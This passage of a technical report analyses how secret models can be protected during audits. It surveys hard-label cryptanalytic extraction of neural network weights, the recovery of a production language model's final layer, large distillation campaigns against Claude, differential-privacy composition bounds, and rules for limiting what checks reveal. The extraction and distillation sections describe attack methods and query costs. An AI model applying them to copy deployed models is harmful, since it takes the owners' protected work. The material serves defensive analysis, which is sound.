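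An earlier hard-label attack, by Yi Chen and colleagues in 2024, took exponential time. Carlini and colleagues argued that their own attack takes only polynomial time and a polynomial number of queries. But when they tested it on trained networks, they read the boundary's direction and the units' states from inside the network, so the tests showed that the steps could work but not how many queries a real attacker would need.

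### Units that almost never switch off

The attack can recover a unit's weights only if it finds inputs at which the unit switches on or off. To test whether this is realistic, Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They fed the networks random inputs and recorded how often each unit was on. Some units were almost always on or almost always off, and how often the most extreme of these were in their rarer state fell exponentially with depth. The number of creases the attack found for a unit was proportional to how often the unit switched. If a unit is off for one random input in a billion, the attacker has to try about a billion inputs to find one that turns it off.

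The attacker can ignore a unit that is almost always off, because it contributes nothing while off, but a unit that is almost always on affects nearly every output. When Ito and colleagues left out one such unit in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth, they got the weights slightly wrong, and collecting more creases reduced the error only up to a point. They conclude that hard-label extraction isn't always polynomial, because finding inputs that switch such units off takes exponentially many queries in deep networks.

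Their solution, cross-layer extraction, recovers the missing unit through its effect on the next layer. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a unit computes max(0, 2x + 100). This unit is always on, so it outputs 2x + 100. A unit in the next layer multiplies that output by 3 and subtracts 299 to get 6x + 1, so it switches at x = −1/6. By finding this switching point, the attacker can reconstruct the combined calculation. The attacker doesn't learn 2, 100, 3 and 299 separately, but doesn't need them as long as the first unit stays on.

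The exponential cost therefore mainly protects the exact model. A rival that accepts a copy with errors on extremely rare inputs can avoid it.

### Extraction from labels alone

In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo extracted trained deep networks using only labels, apparently for the first time (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). Carlini and colleagues had recently given their own demonstration, but on an artificial network whose weights they had chosen to be at right angles to each other, which makes the sides much easier to find.

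Ito and colleagues worked out the sides without further queries. Where a unit is on, its weights help determine which way the boundary faces, so the boundary's direction varies more along those weights than where the unit is off. Given 50 exact creases for each unit in a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, their method got 506 of 510 sides right, while the walking method got 337. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also uses the boundary's direction to find the sides, in polynomial time.

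Ito and colleagues ran the full attack on four smaller networks, each with 784 inputs, ten classes, and four or six hidden layers of 16 units. Two recognised digits and two recognised clothing. The attack recovered every unit except a few that were active on at most 1% of random inputs. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs.

The lowest agreement, 98.5%, is for the four-layer digit network. Ito and colleagues suggest that numerical errors and missing units could explain the disagreements, but missing units can't be the reason here because the attack recovered all 64 of this network's hidden units. They did not report agreement on real images. For the networks with missing units, it could be lower than on random inputs, because a unit that is nearly always off for random inputs might be on for many real digits.

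Extracting the four-layer networks took about 2^32.3 queries, or 5.3 billion, and extracting the six-layer networks took about 2^36.6, or 106 billion. The attacker used nearly all of these queries to collect creases, 20,000 for the smaller networks and 400,000 for the larger. Each crease took about 265,000 queries because the attacker had to find it and then measure the boundary's direction along 784 coordinates on both sides.

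With two more layers, the attack thus needed 20 times the resources, although the network had only 4% more parameters. Two sizes of network aren't enough to show that the resources needed grow exponentially, and Ito and colleagues may have collected more creases than necessary. The networks also had no always-on units, so the experiments don't test how well cross-layer extraction handles them.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, attacked a wider network, with 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 units and ten classes. They needed about 2^24.3 queries for the first layer, 2^30.8 for the second and 2^32.2 for the third, where they stopped after 26 of the 64 units. They recovered the weights only up to sign, so they did not determine on which side of its boundary each unit is active.

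They mainly reduced the computing time. They estimated that the 2025 method would take almost 1,500 hours to sort about 300,000 second-layer creases by unit and recover the weights, while theirs took just over four hours. The number of queries stayed the same, so an owner that counts queries wouldn't notice the improvement.

Chen and colleagues also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, from about 2^31 labels. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so the attacker can combine creases from different positions. An earlier attack on a LeNet-5 that returned full scores took about 2^27.3 queries. Using labels alone therefore took only about 13 times as many queries, although ten 32-bit scores can carry nearly 100 times as much information as a label.

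Results are much weaker for larger image classifiers. Biswas and colleagues tried to rebuild two networks that classify small colour photographs into ten classes. The copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of images, even though the program could read gradients and other information from inside the networks. On the smallest artificial networks they tested, agreement was 99% or more.

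### How far the attacks are above the floor

The counting argument gives the minimum number of labels that an attacker needs. In the network of Chen and colleagues, each hidden layer has 64 × 64 weights and 64 constants, or 4,160 parameters. The output layer has 650, which makes 17,290 in total. At 32 bits each, they hold 553,280 bits. A label chosen from ten classes reveals at most log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, so the minimum is

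(4 × 4,160 + 650) × 32 / log2(10) ≈ 167,000 queries

The attack used 4.9 to 6.7 billion queries, depending on whether the figure for the third layer includes the queries for the earlier layers. That is 29,000 to 40,000 times the minimum for the whole network, but the attack recovered only two complete layers and 26 further units. These have 10,010 parameters, for which the minimum is about 96,000 queries, so the attack used 50,000 to 70,000 times the minimum for the part it recovered.

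Other ways of counting the bits change this less. Ignoring the order of the units and the scale factors that don't affect the labels lowers the minimum by about 2%. Chen and colleagues recovered the first layer's weights to within 2^-44, finer than 32-bit numbers can usually express. Counting 64 bits per parameter would double the minimum.

| Target | What the attack recovered | Queries | Multiple of the minimum |
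|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers of 16 units (Ito and colleagues) | The whole network | 5.3 billion | 41,000 |
| Six hidden layers of 16 units (Ito and colleagues) | All but one to three units | 106 billion | 780,000 |
| Four hidden layers of 64 units (Chen and colleagues) | Two layers and part of a third, up to sign | 4.9 to 6.7 billion | 29,000 to 40,000 |
| Convolutional layers of LeNet-5 (Chen and colleagues) | Both layers | 2.1 billion | 84,000 |

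The multiples in the third row are for the whole network, and those in the last row are for the two convolutional layers alone.

Most of the excess comes from measuring the same things repeatedly. For the four-layer network in the first row, the attacker measures the boundary's direction on both sides of 20,000 creases, with 784 coordinates each time. That gives about 31 million measurements for calculating 13,546 parameters, or roughly 2,300 per parameter. Each measurement takes about 170 queries, including the walk to the crease. That is 17 or 18 times the roughly 10 labels needed to obtain 32 bits if every label revealed its full 3.3 bits. Multiplying 2,300 by this factor gives approximately the 41,000 in the table.

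The attacker needs many creases partly because it can't choose which unit it will find next. It keeps finding units that switch often while it waits for those that rarely do. A method that could steer towards the missing units might need far fewer creases, and Ito and colleagues already do this to fill in some missing weights. They name more efficient collection of creases as an important direction for future work.

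No known result rules out an attack that needs fewer queries on ordinary trained networks, so an owner shouldn't treat a factor of 40,000 as a permanent safety margin. In the other direction, Biswas and colleagues caution that 3.3 bits is the most each label can reveal, which doesn't show that any attack could recover the parameters at that rate. The safe number of queries for a given network therefore lies somewhere in a wide range.

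The number of queries currently needed still matters in practice. At one label a second, the four-layer network would take about 170 years to extract and the six-layer network over 3,000. At 1,000 labels a second, the four-layer network would take about two months and the six-layer network a little over three years.

### What the attacks assume

In these attacks, the rival has much more freedom than most owners would allow. It may submit any numbers as inputs, including ones that look like static, and adjust them by tiny amounts. If a service accepts only images with 256 brightness levels, a bisection along one pixel ends after eight halvings, which locates the boundary far too coarsely to measure its direction accurately.

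Extraction also requires the owner to run the network with high numerical precision. Many deployed models use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and the rounding creates false bends and blurs the real ones. The network also has to stay the same throughout billions of queries. A commitment guarantees this, which helps the rival here as it did in the attacks on averages.

Most attacks assume the rival knows the architecture, but two papers from September 2026 weaken this assumption. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess the number of units in each layer and test the guess by running part of the attack. If the layer has 16 units and they guess 20, the weights they calculate for the next layer end in four zeros. This method needs the network's scores.

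Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, do the same for convolutional networks and can work from either scores or labels. A unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. The pattern of zeros reveals the size of the patch and how far it moves between positions. They identified the architecture of every network they tested, with only a few extra queries. For networks of these types, proof systems that disclose the architecture may therefore reveal little that a capable rival couldn't find out anyway.

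Restricting answers to one bit would not stop the attack if the rival is allowed to choose the test set, though it might slow it somewhat. The rival could test one item at a time, and those verdicts are enough for a bisection, which only needs to tell two classes apart.

The methods also depend on the network being piecewise linear. Researchers have begun to adapt them to other kinds of units, but modern language models combine smooth functions with attention, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. A model with a trillion parameters is about 70 million times larger than the networks that Ito and colleagues extracted.

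### Recovering part of a language model

A language model writes text by scoring every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, choosing one, and repeating the process. Its final layer computes these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed how to recover that layer.

If a model computes 50,000 scores from 1,024 internal numbers, the scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways. A rival that collects more than 1,024 full sets of scores can count these ways and learn how many internal numbers there are. It can then use linear algebra to recover the final layer, except that it can't tell which coordinates the model uses for the internal numbers.

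Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of two OpenAI models, ada (1,024 internal numbers) and babbage (2,048), for under $20. They estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. Ada's final layer contains about 50 million weights, far more than any recovery in the table above. But the attack worked because the final layer is a single linear step and the interface let them reconstruct the scores. It didn't reveal how the earlier layers turn a prompt into the internal numbers. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

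Liu and Moitra, in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (STOC 2025), proved that a rival can copy an entire language model if the model has a simple structure called low rank. The rival chooses the beginning of a text and receives a random continuation. The model's predictions can be written as a table with a row for every possible beginning, a column for every possible continuation, and the probability of each continuation in the cells. The model has low rank if every row is a weighted combination of a few reference rows. If the rank is 3, for example, a rival that knows the rows for three well-chosen beginnings only has to find three weights to work out the row for any other beginning.

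The table is far too large to write down, and small errors could grow as the copy generates each token. Liu and Moitra's algorithm finds suitable reference beginnings without listing the whole table, and corrects the copy's probabilities at each step to keep errors from compounding. It takes polynomial time for any low-rank model, whereas an earlier result by Kakade and colleagues needed a further condition. Large language models may not have a low enough rank for this to be practical, so the theorem is better evidence about simple models, such as hidden Markov models, than about commercial chatbots.

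### Copying a language model's abilities

Companies that copy commercial language models usually use distillation, which means training their own model on the other model's answers, rather than trying to find its weights. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. An owner that looked at each account separately might have seen nothing unusual in the totals.

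Later campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified five distillation campaigns totalling nearly 200 million exchanges and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* dates the Alibaba exchanges to May through July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by about 90% to 99%.

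These exchanges can reveal far more than verdicts because the answers are long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log2(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so a 1,000-token answer can carry up to about 16,600 bits. The realistic figure is much lower because most tokens are easy to predict and some of the rest are chosen at random. For example, if the rival already knows that a model picks "big" or "large" with equal probability, the rival learns nothing about the model from seeing which word it picked, even though the choice carries one bit.

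What the rival learns about the model from each token is therefore a difference:

leakage per token = (uncertainty about the token before the answer) − (uncertainty that would remain if the rival knew the model)

Suppose the rival, using its own language model, has 1 bit of uncertainty per token, and would have 0.8 bits if it knew the hidden model perfectly. Each token then reveals 0.2 bits about the hidden model on average, and an answer of 1,000 tokens reveals 200 bits. These inputs are guesses, and the figure would fall as the rival's model became more like the hidden one. But the estimate suggests that a long answer could easily reveal hundreds of times as much as a verdict.

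At 200 bits each, 200 million exchanges would reveal 4 × 10^10 bits, one four-hundredth of the 1.6 × 10^13 bits in a trillion 16-bit weights. Even at the ceiling of 16,600 bits per answer, the total would be only about a fifth of the bits in the weights. If the answers averaged about 1,000 tokens, the distillers can't have collected enough information to determine the weights of a model that size from scratch. They didn't need to, since they already had capable models and wanted to improve them at particular tasks.

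Even this kind of copying would be slow for a rival that received only verdicts. By the same estimate, the 16 million exchanges reported in February revealed about 3.2 billion bits. Collecting that many would take at least 3.2 billion verdicts, or about 100 years at one a second.

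## Noisy answers and the composition bounds of differential privacy

An owner can also protect its model by answering wrongly some of the time, so that no single answer is conclusive. Differential privacy is the standard theory of how much such noisy answers reveal, and its composition theorems bound the total revealed over many answers. The theory is usually used to protect individual records in a dataset. An owner can adapt it to protect a whole model, but then the noise slows an honest verifier about as much as it slows a rival.

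### Randomised response

Survey researchers use randomised response to ask about embarrassing behaviour. Each respondent privately flips a biased coin, then gives the true answer on heads and the opposite answer on tails. A single answer is poor evidence against anyone, but a researcher who knows the coin's bias can still estimate how common the behaviour is.

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the bias. The respondent tells the truth with probability

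e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

Suppose the lender from the running example answers property queries in this way, with ε = 0.1. It then answers "pass" 52.5% of the time if its model meets the standard and 47.5% of the time if it doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities is e^0.1, or about 1.105, so hearing "pass" moves a rival from even odds that the model meets the standard to odds of 1.105 to 1.

Differential privacy turns this limit on the odds into a general requirement. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

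P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Neighbouring datasets usually differ in one person's record, so the output reveals little about any one person. The second parameter, δ (delta), is roughly the probability that the protection fails. In *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, Steinke (2022) suggests keeping δ to one in a million or less. For randomised response, δ is zero.

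Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, describe the privacy requirement as a limit on how well someone who sees an output can guess which of two neighbouring datasets produced it. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the guesser can't get both kinds of error below 47.5%. Randomised response is the worst case, because a randomised answer about which dataset is the real one can be used to generate the output of any other procedure with the same ε.

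### Adding up many answers

Two answers with ε = 0.1 can multiply the odds by at most 1.105 × 1.105, or e^0.2. Under this rule, called basic composition, the ε values add up, so k answers have a total of at most k × ε. Steinke shows that no smaller total holds with certainty, because some series of answers shift the odds by the full amount.

However, such a series is extremely unlikely. Suppose the rival is deciding between two models that would give opposite verdicts on every question. Each true answer moves the log-odds 0.1 towards the right model, and each false answer moves them 0.1 towards the wrong one. After 100 answers, the log-odds move by the full 10 only if every answer is true, which has a probability of about 10^-28. Usually about 52 or 53 are true, and the log-odds move towards the right model by about 0.5, give or take 1.

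The advanced composition theorem, which Dwork and others proved in 2010, makes use of this. If the owner accepts a small failure probability δ, the total for k answers is at most

ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

The first term accounts for lucky runs of true answers and grows with the square root of k, while the second accounts for the steady drift towards the truth and grows in proportion to k. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^-6, the second term is larger beyond about 2,500 answers. For fewer than 35 answers, basic composition gives a lower total than the two terms combined.

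Kairouz and colleagues found the lowest total that holds for every procedure with given values of ε and δ, and a simpler formula that comes close to it. The drift term in that formula is about half as large as the one above.

| Way of adding up, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^-6 | Total for 100 answers | Total for 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 10 | 1,000 |
| Advanced composition | 6.3 | 158 |
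| Simpler formula of Kairouz and colleagues | 5.8 | 103 |
| Optimal composition | about 4.7 | about 97 |

The gaps at 100 answers are typical. In the examples in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), the totals from advanced composition are 30% to 40% above the optimum, and those from the simpler formula are about 20% above it.

Even the optimal total can overstate how much the answers usually reveal. A total of 4.7 allows the odds to shift by a factor of about 110, but a rival that asks one question 100 times and takes the majority answer is right only 69% of the time. The totals describe what an unusually lucky rival could learn, so they are the right measure for an owner that wants a guarantee.

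### When the rival decides as it goes

These theorems let the rival choose each question after seeing earlier answers, but they require the owner to fix the number of answers and their ε values in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) points out this limitation and gives the example of an analyst who keeps asking until a noisy answer exceeds some threshold. Nobody knows beforehand how many questions that will take, so no fixed total applies.

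Rogers and colleagues proposed two tools for this situation. A privacy filter starts with a fixed budget and stops the questioning before the total privacy loss exceeds it. A privacy odometer has no budget but gives a running upper bound on the loss, which must hold whenever somebody chooses to stop.

Adding up the ε values works for both tools, but using the advanced formula as a running total doesn't. The formula's bound fails with probability at most δ when the number of answers is fixed in advance. But a rival that watches its progress can stop at an unusually lucky moment, and the chance that the bound fails at some point in a long series is larger than δ.

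Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, showed that a filter can avoid almost all of the extra cost. For answers with δ = 0, theirs lets the questioner continue as long as

√(2 × ln(1/δ) × V) + V/2 ≤ budget

where V is the sum of the squares of the ε values and δ is the failure probability for the whole series. With a budget of 10 and δ = 10^-6, basic composition allows 100 answers with ε = 0.1, and this filter allows 270. Because the rule uses squares, one answer with ε = 0.1 costs as much as four with ε = 0.05. An owner could therefore let a verifier decide during the audit which questions deserve clearer answers.

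Odometers give looser bounds because they must hold at every stopping point. Whitehouse and colleagues constructed three, one of which has a constant that the owner can tune. With one reasonable setting, it would read about 8.0 after 100 answers and 107 after 10,000, compared with 5.8 and 103 when the owner fixes the number of answers beforehand.

Two groups independently proved in 2026 that a filter can't, in general, be improved by tracking the exact loss from each answer instead of a summary like ε. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) describes a questioner who can continue in either of two ways after the first answer. Either would stay within the budget if chosen beforehand, but one is better for guessers who must avoid false alarms and the other for guessers who must avoid misses. By choosing between them after seeing the first answer, the questioner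 can learn more than the budget allows.

The damage is limited, at least for budgets stated as an ε and a δ. In *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved that the true values exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows only as a power of the logarithms of 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds. They also designed a valid filter that allows, in the average case, about 1.57 times as many simple ε-private answers as an earlier filter based on Gaussian noise. They report that the standard composition results hold unchanged when several series of questions run at the same time. An owner can therefore count all its verifiers' questions against one budget, and should do so if the verifiers might share their answers.

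### What the usual guarantee protects

Suppose the lender fitted its weights to the records of past borrowers with a differentially private training method. The privacy guarantee limits what anyone can learn about one borrower from the weights or from anything computed from them. It would still hold if the lender published all five weights, so it does nothing to keep the model secret.

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) considers a developer who trains a language model privately and then releases it. An attacker may send any number of prompts, receives the model's full next-token probabilities for each, and tries to recover a document from the training data. The attacker wins if the document is on its final list of guesses. The analysis limits the length of this list but not the number of prompts, because the model itself is not secret.

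Protecting the training data is different from protecting the model, though the two are easily confused. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) presents differential privacy as a defence against both model extraction and attacks that reveal whether someone's data was in the training set, on the grounds that no individual data point has much influence on the model's responses. But a rival can copy the responses without knowing which data points shaped them. Private training also adds noise only during training, so the finished model can answer every later question exactly and consistently, which suits the extraction attacks described above.

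### Treating any two models as neighbours

The composition theorems don't depend on what the secret is. Regehr and colleagues note that their conclusions hold for any pair of datasets, similar or not. The pair could also be two models. An owner can therefore protect its model by adding noise to the answers, as long as it defines "neighbours" suitably.

The strictest choice is to treat every pair of possible models as neighbours. This is equivalent to local privacy, in which each person randomises their own data before handing it over, and the answer must reveal little about which of the possible values they have. Here the owner is the only person, and the whole model is their data.

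In the running example, the rival starts with 2^40 equally likely sets of weights. Suppose the lender answers every question by randomised response with ε = 0.1 and a fresh coin flip. Each answer multiplies the odds on the true weights by at most e^0.1, so reaching even odds takes at least

40 × ln(2) / 0.1 ≈ 277.3

or 278 answers. Reaching 99% confidence takes at least 324.

A rival could reach even odds this quickly by guessing a set of weights, asking 278 times whether the guess is right, and getting "yes" every time. But the guess has only one chance in a trillion of being right. Even if it is right, the chance that all 278 answers are true is less than one in 10^77.

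If the lender can accept a one-in-a-million risk, it can give many more answers under the formula of Kairouz and colleagues. The total reaches 40 × ln(2), or about 27.7, only after about 1,490 answers. Before then, the rival has at most one chance in a million of reaching even odds.

A different calculation shows how long the rival would usually take. Communication engineers define the capacity of a noisy channel as the most information that each use of it can carry on average. For a yes-or-no answer that is true 52.5% of the time, the capacity is

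1 − h(0.475) ≈ 0.0018 bits

where h is the entropy formula used earlier for predictable verdicts. Collecting 40 bits at this rate takes about 22,000 answers. By a standard result in coding theory, a rival that may ask any yes-or-no question, and may stop once it is 99% sure, could finish in about 23,000 on average.

Both figures are correct because they measure different things. The 278 is a guarantee that holds however lucky the rival is, so it suits an owner that wants a hard limit on the number of answers. The 22,000 is an average, useful for judging how much work the noise creates for a rival that wants to succeed reliably.

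The average would be a poor hard limit. If each question splits the candidates randomly in half, a normal approximation gives the rival about a 2% chance of identifying the weights after 10,000 answers and about a 50% chance after 20,000. An owner that wants to keep the risk very low should use the limit of 278 answers, or 1,490 if it accepts a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

Prior knowledge reduces both figures. If the rival knows that the owner chose one of 1,000 public models, it needs at least 70 answers to reach even odds, and the capacity calculation gives about 5,500. Noise alone also causes little delay if the rival can ask quickly. At one answer a second, 22,000 answers take about six hours.

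### The cost to an honest verifier

An honest verifier that needs only one verdict faces the same noise. It can repeat its question and take the majority answer, but it needs about 1,100 freshly randomised answers to reach 95% confidence. On average, about 577 of these will be true, with a standard deviation of about 17. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 550 are true, which happens about one time in twenty.

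Without noise, the verifier needs one answer and the rival needs at least 40. With noise, the verifier needs about 1,100 answers to reach only 95% confidence, and the rival needs about 22,000. The rival's number grows by a factor of about 550, half the verifier's increase, because the rival can ask many different questions and combine the answers efficiently, while the verifier has to keep asking the same one.

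Weaker noise makes both tasks quicker:

| ε | Chance that an answer is true | Answers for one verdict at 95% confidence | Fewest answers for even odds on the weights | Answers needed to collect 40 bits on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,100 | 278 | about 22,000 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 11 | 28 | about 250 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 1 | 10 | about 55 |

In each row, collecting 40 bits takes 20 to 55 times as many answers as reaching one reliable verdict. Without noise the ratio is 40, so noise doesn't consistently favour the verifier.

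The owner can't avoid this by using cleverer noise. If any two models count as neighbours, some pair of neighbours has one model that should pass and one that should fail. The guessing limit of Kairouz and colleagues shows that keeping both kinds of error at 5% requires e^ε to be at least 19, so ε must be at least 2.94. This minimum applies to the total ε for everything the verifier sees, whether that is one answer or thousands.

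An owner that wants to give a reliable verdict should therefore give one fairly clear answer. A single answer with ε = 2.94 provides 95% confidence. Reaching the same confidence with 1,100 answers at ε = 0.1 each brings the total ε to about 23 by the simpler formula, nearly eight times as much, and gives a rival 1,100 chances to change the question.

### Scaling the protection with distance

Local privacy hides the difference between a good model and a terrible one as thoroughly as the difference between two near-copies. An owner may not want this, because telling good models from terrible ones is the purpose of an audit. It can instead let the protection weaken as models become less alike. If d(m, m′) is some distance between models m and m′, the requirement becomes

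P[answer, given m] ≤ e^(ε × d(m, m′)) × P[answer, given m′]

Suppose the distance between two models is the number of items on which they disagree in a fixed 1,000-item test. The owner reports how many items its model gets right, plus random noise from a Laplace distribution, whose probability falls by a factor of e^0.1 for each additional item of error. Changing the model's answer on one item changes the true count by at most one, so the reported count shifts the odds between two models that differ on one item by at most a factor of e^0.1. For models that disagree on 100 items, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000.

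In 95% of cases, the noise is less than 30 items, and the verifier learns the model's accuracy to within three percentage points from one answer. If the standard is 90% and the model scores 95%, the reported count falls below the standard less than 1% of the time.

But the answer also reveals much more. If every count from 0 to 1,000 were equally likely beforehand, the noisy count would reveal about four bits on average, over 2,000 times as much as a randomised verdict with ε = 0.1. A rival that is allowed to choose many overlapping sets of items can cancel out much of the noise, as in the attacks on averages. The composition theorems still apply, with ε multiplied by the distance between the two models.

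This protection works best against a rival that needs an exact copy, since the answers are least useful for distinguishing models that are nearly the same. It does little against a rival that needs only 97% agreement, because any near-copy would be good enough. The distance should therefore reflect what the owner wants to hide. For example, two models that differ only in the lowest price the owner will accept may disagree on many test items. To hide that price, the owner should define the distance between the two models as small, which requires more noise in any answer that would tell them apart.

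### Repeated questions and stored answers

Averaging works only if the lender flips a new coin each time. If it stores its first noisy answer and repeats it, asking again reveals nothing new. The lender can do the same without storing answers by computing each coin flip from a secret key and the text of the question, so the same question always gets the same flip.

Stored answers also prevent an honest verifier from averaging out the noise. With ε = 0.1, the verifier would get the same answer however often it asked, and that answer would have a 52.5% chance of being true. Stored answers are therefore useful only with weaker noise, such as one answer with ε of about 3.

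A rival can try to get around the stored answer by rewording the question. "Do you approve at least 14 of the 32 applicants?" and "Do you refuse at most 18?" always have the same true answer, but each would get its own coin flip. The rival can also ask whether accuracy is at least 90%, then at least 90.01%, and so on, since the true verdicts will nearly always agree. An owner can prevent this by offering a fixed list of questions. An owner who accepts any question usually can't tell which ones are equivalent, so they should count every new wording against the privacy budget.

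Random errors also let a dishonest owner lie and attribute the false answer to chance. To prevent this, the owner could commit to the secret key along with the model, combine the key with a random number from the verifier, and give a zero-knowledge proof that it computed each coin flip correctly.

In *CREDIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested averaging against a neural network with noisy outputs. They add Gaussian noise to the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent inputs. The noise is meant to let an owner prove later that a suspicious model is a copy, not to prevent copying. The attacker had a fixed number of queries and could use them on many different inputs or ask about fewer inputs several times each.

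| Times the attacker asked about each input | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 4 | 28% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 10 | 17% |

Shen and colleagues found that, with this noise and a fixed number of queries, an attacker gains more from new inputs than from repeated ones. They conclude that averaging is inefficient and impractical for an attacker. But an attacker that asks about each input ten times has only a tenth as many inputs, which could by itself explain the fall in accuracy. The test doesn't compare copies trained on the same inputs with and without averaging, so it doesn't show what an attacker with more queries could gain.

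The noise was also mild. In the main image experiments, it lowered the protected networks' accuracy by only about 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, and the copy in the averaging test reached 73% without any averaging. But with randomised response at ε = 0.1, a single answer carries almost no information, and averaging is the obvious way to get a verdict. The test therefore doesn't show that an owner using strong noise can do without stored answers.

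*CREDIT* also includes an information bound that grows in proportion to the number of data entries, much as the capacity calculation grows with the number of answers. Shen and colleagues describe this bound as tight, although their proof reaches only a quarter of it. The bound limits how much two models' embeddings of the same inputs can have in common. More importantly, because the unknown quantity in the theorem is the input data, the bound does not limit how much a rival can learn about the model by asking more questions.

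## Rules that limit what a series of checks reveals

An owner can give exact answers and still limit what they reveal by setting rules for which questions a verifier may ask, how the owner reports results and when the owner stops answering. These rules usually hinder an honest verifier less than noise does, because most of them leave each answer reliable. But they all have gaps, many of which arise because a failed check or a refusal to answer reveals far more than an expected pass.

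### Fixing the questions in advance

With a fixed list, the two sides agree on every question before the owner answers any of them. This can greatly reduce what the verdicts reveal, although the maximum is still ten bits for ten verdicts. For the lender with 1,024 possible credit-score cutoffs, a rival that can choose each question after seeing the previous answers finds the cutoff in ten questions. If it has to name ten scores in advance, it learns only which of eleven ranges contains the cutoff, which is at most log2(11) ≈ 3.5 bits. To be sure of the exact cutoff, it would need to list 1,023 scores.

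The benefit disappears if the list may contain any question. A rival can write down the forty questions about binary digits beforehand. The random signs in the attack that Opoku and Banahene simulated don't depend on earlier answers either, so the analyst could submit all 240 questions at the start. The owner therefore has to consider what all the answers on the list would reveal together.

A fixed list of checks can still allow follow-up questions. Opoku and Banahene let an auditor write a menu of permitted changes to the audit beforehand and choose among them after seeing results. They designed this to keep the statistics valid. By their formula, an audit of 35 checks with a menu of 100 options needs about 64% more records for the same margin of error. An owner could adapt the method by vetting every branch of the menu before the audit starts.

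If the list of checks is fixed, the owner also learns exactly what its model has to pass. Nuclear inspectors face this problem when they check a few agreed attributes of a warhead, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Once the thresholds are set, the country being inspected knows which ways of removing material would go unnoticed, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. For a hidden model, the verifier can solve this by committing to its list first and revealing it only after the owner has committed to its model. The owner may still reject the list if the verifier asks for too much, provided that it bases this decision on the list alone.

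### One verdict for ten controls

A bank with ten controls can publish ten verdicts, or it can publish a single verdict on whether all ten hold. The single verdict reveals at most one bit on average, compared with up to ten. How much the bank really saves depends on the result. Suppose each control has a 99% chance of passing, independently of the others:

| Result | Ten separate verdicts | One joint verdict |
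|---|---|---|
| All ten pass | 0.145 bits | 0.145 bits |
| Exactly one fails | 6.8 bits | 3.4 bits |
| Average over all results | 0.81 bits | 0.45 bits |

A joint pass reveals exactly as much as ten separate passes, because it happens only if all ten controls pass. A joint result therefore reveals less than ten separate results only when at least one control fails.

This also means that a regulator can't tell from a joint fail whether the bank discriminates or has missed a minor target. If one control failed, the regulator can find it by testing half of the bundle, then half of what remains, and so on. This takes at most four more verdicts, which reveal the bits that the joint verdict left hidden.

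A rival that can choose the bundle can easily get around the rule by combining the control it wants to learn about with nine that it already knows will pass. The owner should therefore fix the bundle and refuse requests for other combinations.

### Warheads, and checks that both sides expect to pass

An answer that the verifier can already predict reveals almost nothing, as the entropy formula showed. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), also by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes an inspection system based on this principle. Inspectors must confirm that an object is a genuine warhead, while its owner, the host, must not reveal the design.

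Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs to inspect and finds that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts. If he finds 752 in both, he knows that the bags match, but not whether they held 40 marbles each or 50. If he finds 752 and 755, he learns that the bags differ by exactly three marbles.

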